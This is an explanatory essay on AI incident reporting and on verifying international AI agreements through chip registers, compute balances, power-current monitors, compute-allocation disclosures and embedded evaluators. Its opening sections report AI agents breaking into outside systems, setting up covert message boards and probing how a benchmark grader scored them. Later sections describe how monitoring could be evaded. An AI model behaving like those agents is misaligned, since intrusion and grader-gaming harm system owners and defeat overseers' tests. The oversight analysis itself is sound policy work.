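A company may report an incident late because it kept quiet or because it didn't know about the incident. A legal deadline helps only with the first problem. California's 15-day deadline, for example, starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that looks less carefully has less to report and doesn't miss the deadline. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and testing, which should help it discover incidents sooner.

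Outside pressure was a major reason for OpenAI's decision to publish. In early September, researchers and journalists revealed that its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI then promised a regular system for disclosing such behaviour and published its first six cases within weeks (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". An analyst quoted in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) called the new process a step in the right direction but noted that it is internal and voluntary. OpenAI still decides which cases to publish and how serious they are. In early October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more cases would follow but none as severe as those already public (Constantin,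 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*), though nobody outside the company could check this at the time.

The Medicare breach shows a different gap. Reports under California's law go to a Californian office and those under the EU's code go to Brussels, so a government elsewhere would not necessarily learn from them that an AI agent had entered its systems. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", despite considering its direct effects minor.

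California's officials did not count the Hugging Face breach as a reportable incident, but OpenAI did notify the EU. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU's rules did not require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with one another. The brief recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It adds that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, the companies, victims and government testers, not from any mandatory reporting system.

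OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spend six days at its offices investigating the Hugging Face breach. According to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they concluded that the intrusion was reconnaissance within a much larger project. The agents had been trying to work out how a benchmark's automated grader would judge them, and had set up message boards to share what they learned. OpenAI had correctly reported that its models broke in, and the outside investigators added an explanation that matters for prevention. A company that thinks it has a security problem will build a stronger barrier around its tests, but if it thinks its models have learned to chase grades, it will also change how it trains them.

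Anthropic's interpretation of its own incidents also changed. It told Congress in a letter that the break-ins by its models were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, which had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a list of criticisms which says that the company later retreated from that position, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the letter better. By September Anthropic judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned. The misconfiguration explains why the models could reach outside systems, but not why they attacked them.

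In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic at least describes how it searched, which gives outsiders something to assess. The company says it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, and reported three incidents in July. In August, while preparing material for METR, it noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, the one from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

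Finding all four again is encouraging, but the same company ran both searches and used an AI model in each. As with the nuclear cases, the searches were not independent, so the overlap is weak evidence of how many incidents remain hidden. Anthropic found the fourth case itself because it had to assemble its records for METR, and it might not have gone back to those transcripts otherwise.

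## How an AI declaration could be checked

Anthropic found the fourth of its break-ins while assembling records for METR, an outside group it had voluntarily given access. A system that didn't depend on developers volunteering access would need rules about what they must declare, and verifiers able to test those declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system might work. It adapts a framework used by the IAEA to AI projects that keep thousands of high-end chips busy for months. Companies would declare in confidence which large clusters of chips they own and what they run on them, including the models, data and code.

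The checkers would then have four questions to answer:

- Did the declared work happen as the company described it?
- Does the declared work comply with the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work?
- Does anyone have a large data centre that they haven't declared?

In the language of nuclear safeguards, a declaration is incorrect if it describes a training run falsely and incomplete if it leaves out a hidden run or data centre. Compliance is a separate matter, because an honest declaration can still reveal a breach. For example, a company might openly list training data that contains prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody notices.

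A company that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. Suppose the checkers have a 90% chance of spotting a false description, a forbidden model or an undeclared job, but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre. A company that could build such a centre would face only a 30% chance of being caught, however good the other checks were.

Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, each of which could eventually help with all four questions:

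| Source of evidence | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved system software and keep signed records of their work | Attackers can probably defeat current versions, so some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
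| Physical sensors | Meters record signals such as power use, which checkers compare with the declared work | Checkers also need secure computers of their own |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Checkers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence through informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other parties can't easily verify it |

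In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought that verification methods relying on people could start with little preparation, but they expected determined cheats to get around the technical methods until research had advanced a good deal. David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, came to a similar view in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026). He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the tools for supervising running data centres aren't ready.

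### Did the declared work happen?

Checkers could repeat part of a training run. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model. The checkers would pick some stretches of the run at random, train from one saved copy to the next on their own computers, and see whether they got the same result.

If a developer divides a training run into 1,000 stretches and falsifies 30 of them, checkers who repeat 100 at random have about a 96% chance of picking at least one false stretch. This would take a tenth of the original compute, which for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations is about as much as DeepSeek reported using to train V3. A single false stretch would escape nine times out of ten, so the method is better at detecting widespread falsification than isolated changes. The developer has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the checkers will test, as with the warheads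 under New START.

The method also assumes that an honest developer's results can be reproduced. Rounding can make the same calculation come out slightly differently on different chips, so checkers need to know how much difference to tolerate. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, how to recognise code and data designed to cheat such a test.

To repeat the work, checkers need the model, the training data and the code, which are what a competitor or a foreign government would most like to steal. One solution is a small computing cluster, secured by both sides, that could take in a lot of information but release only a short answer, such as "matches" or "doesn't match". These clusters still have to be built. Some AI chips already have a similar feature called Confidential Computing, which lets a program that both sides have approved use encrypted data without exposing it. The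 UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, running safety tests in confidence. The pilot is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the feature would withstand an attack by a government.

Both sides would also need the same rules for counting compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that ambiguities create loopholes and that badly chosen rules could discourage precautions. If the compute for safety tests counted towards a legal threshold, for example, a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to run fewer tests.

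### Does the work comply with the rules?

Once checkers know which model a company trained, they can test it in the same secure cluster. They need to run the model, but they don't need to copy its weights. Because a result of "pass" or "fail" reveals very little about the model, the company might let the checkers keep their questions secret, so that it can't train the model to pass.

The timing of tests also matters. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Baker and colleagues consider a rule that would require tests at regular intervals as training compute grows.

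Building a secure place to run the tests may be easier than writing good tests. Officials would first have to turn an aim such as "don't help terrorists make weapons" into something a checker can measure, and a low benchmark score is only a rough measure of that aim. Even a perfectly secure cluster would not stop a model from detecting that it was being tested.

### Did the declared data centres do anything else?

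A checker can draw up a balance for chips, much like the one inspectors use to calculate material unaccounted for at a plutonium plant. Suppose an operator declares a data centre with 100,000 chips and accounts for its use over 90 days. These figures are invented for illustration and come from no company or published proposal:

| | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours) | 216 |
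| Declared training | 90 |
| Declared work for customers | 75 |
| Declared experiments | 22 |
| Idle or under repair | 16 |
| Unaccounted for | 13 |

About 6% of the time is missing. If each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, the missing compute is:

13 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. To keep the gap below the threshold, the operator would have to account for about 97% of the chips' time. An operator with a million such chips would have to account for 99.7%. The plutonium plant had the same problem, because a fixed percentage error is a larger amount when the total is larger.

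A gap of this size could easily have an innocent cause, such as a logging failure or repairs that staff forgot to record. The pattern of the missing hours would help checkers tell whether it does. If 6,000 chips have no records for the whole 90 days, someone could have trained a large model on them. Training one would have been much harder if the records for every chip are missing about an hour and a half a day, at different times. Baker and colleagues suggest that checkers first ask for clarification and, if the answers don't satisfy them, move on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary halt to the cluster.

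An operator could also fill the gap with false entries, so checkers need their own measurement. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested one that requires no access to the model or its data. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip most developers use for AI. A program learned to recognize the current when the chip was idle or answering users' requests, the permitted uses. It then had to flag anything else, without seeing examples of forbidden training beforehand.

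The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods of training, including those Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When he hid training by alternating it with permitted work, continuous monitoring caught all 188 episodes, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The results are impressive for such a simple measurement, but a large data centre would be much harder to monitor. At the same false alarm rate, 100,000 monitors would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day. Checkers would probably have to ignore single alarms and look for many chips changing behaviour together, as they do in a large training run. Kimpson also chose the disguises himself, and a government with more time and money might find better ones.

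The method depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost continuously while the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. But if the operator trained a model while making the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training and raise no alarm during permitted work. Checkers would therefore have to supervise the recording. They would also need tamper-proof enclosures and a reliable way to predict how much power a declared job should use, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

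### Are there undeclared data centres?

Sensors in a declared data centre can't detect a cluster somewhere else. To search for one, checkers could start with a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner. They would need manufacturers' sales records and the right to visit the places where the chips are supposed to be.

Suppose the register lists 100,000 chips at one site, but the owner has secretly moved 5,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 60 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The visit is justified because the missing 5,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

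A register doesn't help governments find chips that were never entered in it, such as those made in a secret factory or sold before the register existed. Governments would have to look for these with satellites, informants and records of electricity use. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* argues that large-scale AI development is detectable because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. This argument is good for the largest projects, but a cluster of 10,000 chips is less conspicuous. It might use about as much power as 10,000 American homes, and so do many factories. The owner could also put the cluster inside a known data centre or spread it over several buildings.

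Governments already have many of the tools for this search. Their use in Iraq and Iran shows that these tools can work, but also that a search can take years. The first practical step would be setting up the register, since every chip that leaves a factory unregistered makes the later search harder.

### Which nuclear tools would be easiest to copy

Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She considered how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to set it up, and how long that would take. She described three in detail.

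She rates a database of public information as highly feasible. Twice a day, the IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Software labels each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard it. The review takes each analyst five minutes to an hour a day. An AI version could add patents and shipping records for chips. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any company or government.

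Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Companies already publish system cards, but they would add more only out of goodwill. She suggests that governments could encourage companies to do so by warning of legislation, since companies would prefer to avoid new restrictions.

An inventory of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating. It would list the chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, and companies would send it confidentially to a central authority. Krawec considers the idea sound but thinks it would require an international body with the power to demand the information, and no such body exists.

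These ratings measure how easily someone could set up each tool, not how useful it would be. The inventory, which she rates lowest, is the most useful for checking a declaration. A database of public information can't contain compute figures that companies haven't published, and nobody can draw up the balance for chips without an inventory. Her low rating may be too pessimistic for a single country. The 2023 American order required owners of large clusters to report their location and computing power, and it didn't need an international authority to do so.

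### Publishing how a company divides its compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a four-step method for companies to account for all the compute they use. They want to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, and a company that promised to do this would need a way to prove it.

The company first logs every job. Each entry records the job's chip-hours, the type of chip and when the job ran. Depending on the job, the entry also identifies the person or customer responsible, the model and the data. If an AI agent started the job, the log has to show which agent, so a reader can trace the work to whoever began it. The company also logs customers' conversations unless it has promised not to keep them.

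Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 hours, and estimates how long the chips were idle. It then sorts the jobs, using people and AI systems to decide whether each one contributed to more capable models. Dean and Larsen define this category broadly, though they admit that the boundary is hard to draw. An experiment that improves both safety and capability counts as capability research, so a company can't exclude it by labeling it safety research.

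The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. The table shows an invented example from the proposal, before and after a company slows its research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Work for customers that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
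| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Along with the shares, the company would explain its method, estimate its error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from the "other research" category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category actually went to capability research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project, though a reader would still have to recognise it from the company's description.

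Finally, an independent auditor checks the disclosure. As Lifland explains, the auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see follows the published shares and that the company isn't using other compute hidden from the auditor.

The proposal has weaknesses at each of these steps. Companies may misclassify work, perhaps unintentionally, or leave out compute that belongs to someone else. Executives may lie, or staff may mislead them. Dean and Larsen say the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They believe extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. No company has tested this. Larsen and Dean (2026) add on the AI Futures Project's blog that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

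A check with an error of 6% could show whether a company had cut capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%. But that error would be far too large to rule out a single secret training run, as the balance for 100,000 chips showed. The proposal is therefore much better suited to checking a company's priorities than to enforcing a threshold in FLOP.

Dean and Larsen want false disclosures to carry a penalty. Companies could first include the figures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later report them in financial statements, where a false figure could carry a heavier penalty. Chief executives and boards would then have a strong reason to check the numbers themselves before signing. A similar check might have helped South Korea's government before March 2004, when it told the IAEA that its laser research used no nuclear material. The research institute was reportedly still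 hiding the experiments from its ministry at the time.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report three things, one of which is compute allocation, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. The company says it wants outside evaluators to monitor such figures, but it dropped METR's planned check of the same subject, which makes that promise harder to rely on for now.

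### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, and it gives compute as an example of information it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. METR may therefore learn a good deal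 about Anthropic's compute that never reaches the public.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors. The staff will look at training, testing and use inside the company.

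Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' reasoning, some of OpenAI's private tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI decides whether they can see more, and it must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides the equipment.

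OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information from Transluce's report. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about, but it can tell readers what access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than having no outside reader, but the committee belongs to the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

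Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. Both points seem right. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a more complete assessment in early 2027, which will show whether the pilot was a first step toward the promised access or a substitute for it.

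These assessors mostly examine how models behave and how well the companies test them. None of the published plans for the OpenAI pilot includes counting chips or searching for undeclared training runs. The assessors also work by invitation, and a company that has made only a voluntary agreement can decline to renew it. An IAEA inspector, by contrast, has a legal right to enter a declared plant, although states can reject individual inspectors.

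The assessors also need standards. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor argues that the accord should include rules for auditors, partly to protect careful ones from cheaper competitors who do less. Without such rules, a company could choose the auditor who asked the fewest questions.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Krawec notes that critics have often dismissed the idea of an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable. The comparison with nuclear safeguards is strongest for hardware. Inspectors can count chips as they count fuel assemblies, and the largest data centres are too big to hide easily. Few companies make the best chips, so governments can restrict who gets them. Plutonium powder is in some ways harder to account for than chips, because workers have to weigh it and repeated measurements differ slightly.

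Inspectors can learn very little about an owner's intentions from finding its chips. Separated plutonium in an undeclared building is a violation, but inspectors who find 10,000 chips still have to learn what the chips were doing, since the same chips could train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. Calculations also don't leave traces like the uranium particles that inspectors found in Iran years after the work had ended, so checkers would have to monitor the chips while they ran or rely on records. Baker and colleagues accept these limits but argue that tracking electricity, data or algorithms instead would be worse. Electricity has even more uses than chips, and data and algorithms take up so little space that inspectors could hardly search for them.

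Copying is a more serious difficulty. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would reveal 8 kg of missing plutonium. A model with 250 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would fit on a portable drive. Accounting for chips can therefore help to show who trained a model, but not who has a copy. Checkers could look for the thousands of chips needed to run a copy for millions of users, but running it only a few times would not require that many. Baker and colleagues think security features in chips or network taps might eventually cover such small-scale use, but power sensors and whistleblowers probably would not.

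Better methods also reduce the compute a given model requires. If they cut it by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in three years, and 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example could train it in 11 days. Baker and colleagues say that checks on compute can't hold back a particular ability forever. They would apply the checks to the newest and most capable models, so that governments have time to understand those models and prepare defences before others can build them. This aim is reasonable, but much more modest than that of nuclear safeguards, which have no planned end.

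AI declarations could go through governments, as nuclear declarations to the IAEA do, even though private companies hold most of the facts about AI. Companies run many nuclear plants too, and national law makes them report. A government that joined an AI agreement could place the same duty on its own developers. Baker and colleagues suggest also requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations they find, so that silence about an obvious violation would suggest complicity. A government can do this only if it employs people who understand the companies' reports, and many nuclear authorities have struggled with that for decades.

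The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better model for handling these last difficulties, because its inspectors already routinely visit private factories that use listed chemicals for ordinary purposes. There are probably far fewer large AI data centres than the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to chemical inspections, so inspectors could visit each one much more often.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has weaknesses as a model for AI inspections. An inspector can often see from a factory's pipes and tanks that it isn't set up to make nerve agents. But a data centre that can train one large model can train another, so a visit would reveal little without logs or sensors. The convention's staff also can't start a challenge inspection, and no government has requested one. An AI agreement that borrowed the convention's approach to industry would do better to use the IAEA's rules on access,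 which let the agency's staff request a visit when a declaration appears inconsistent.
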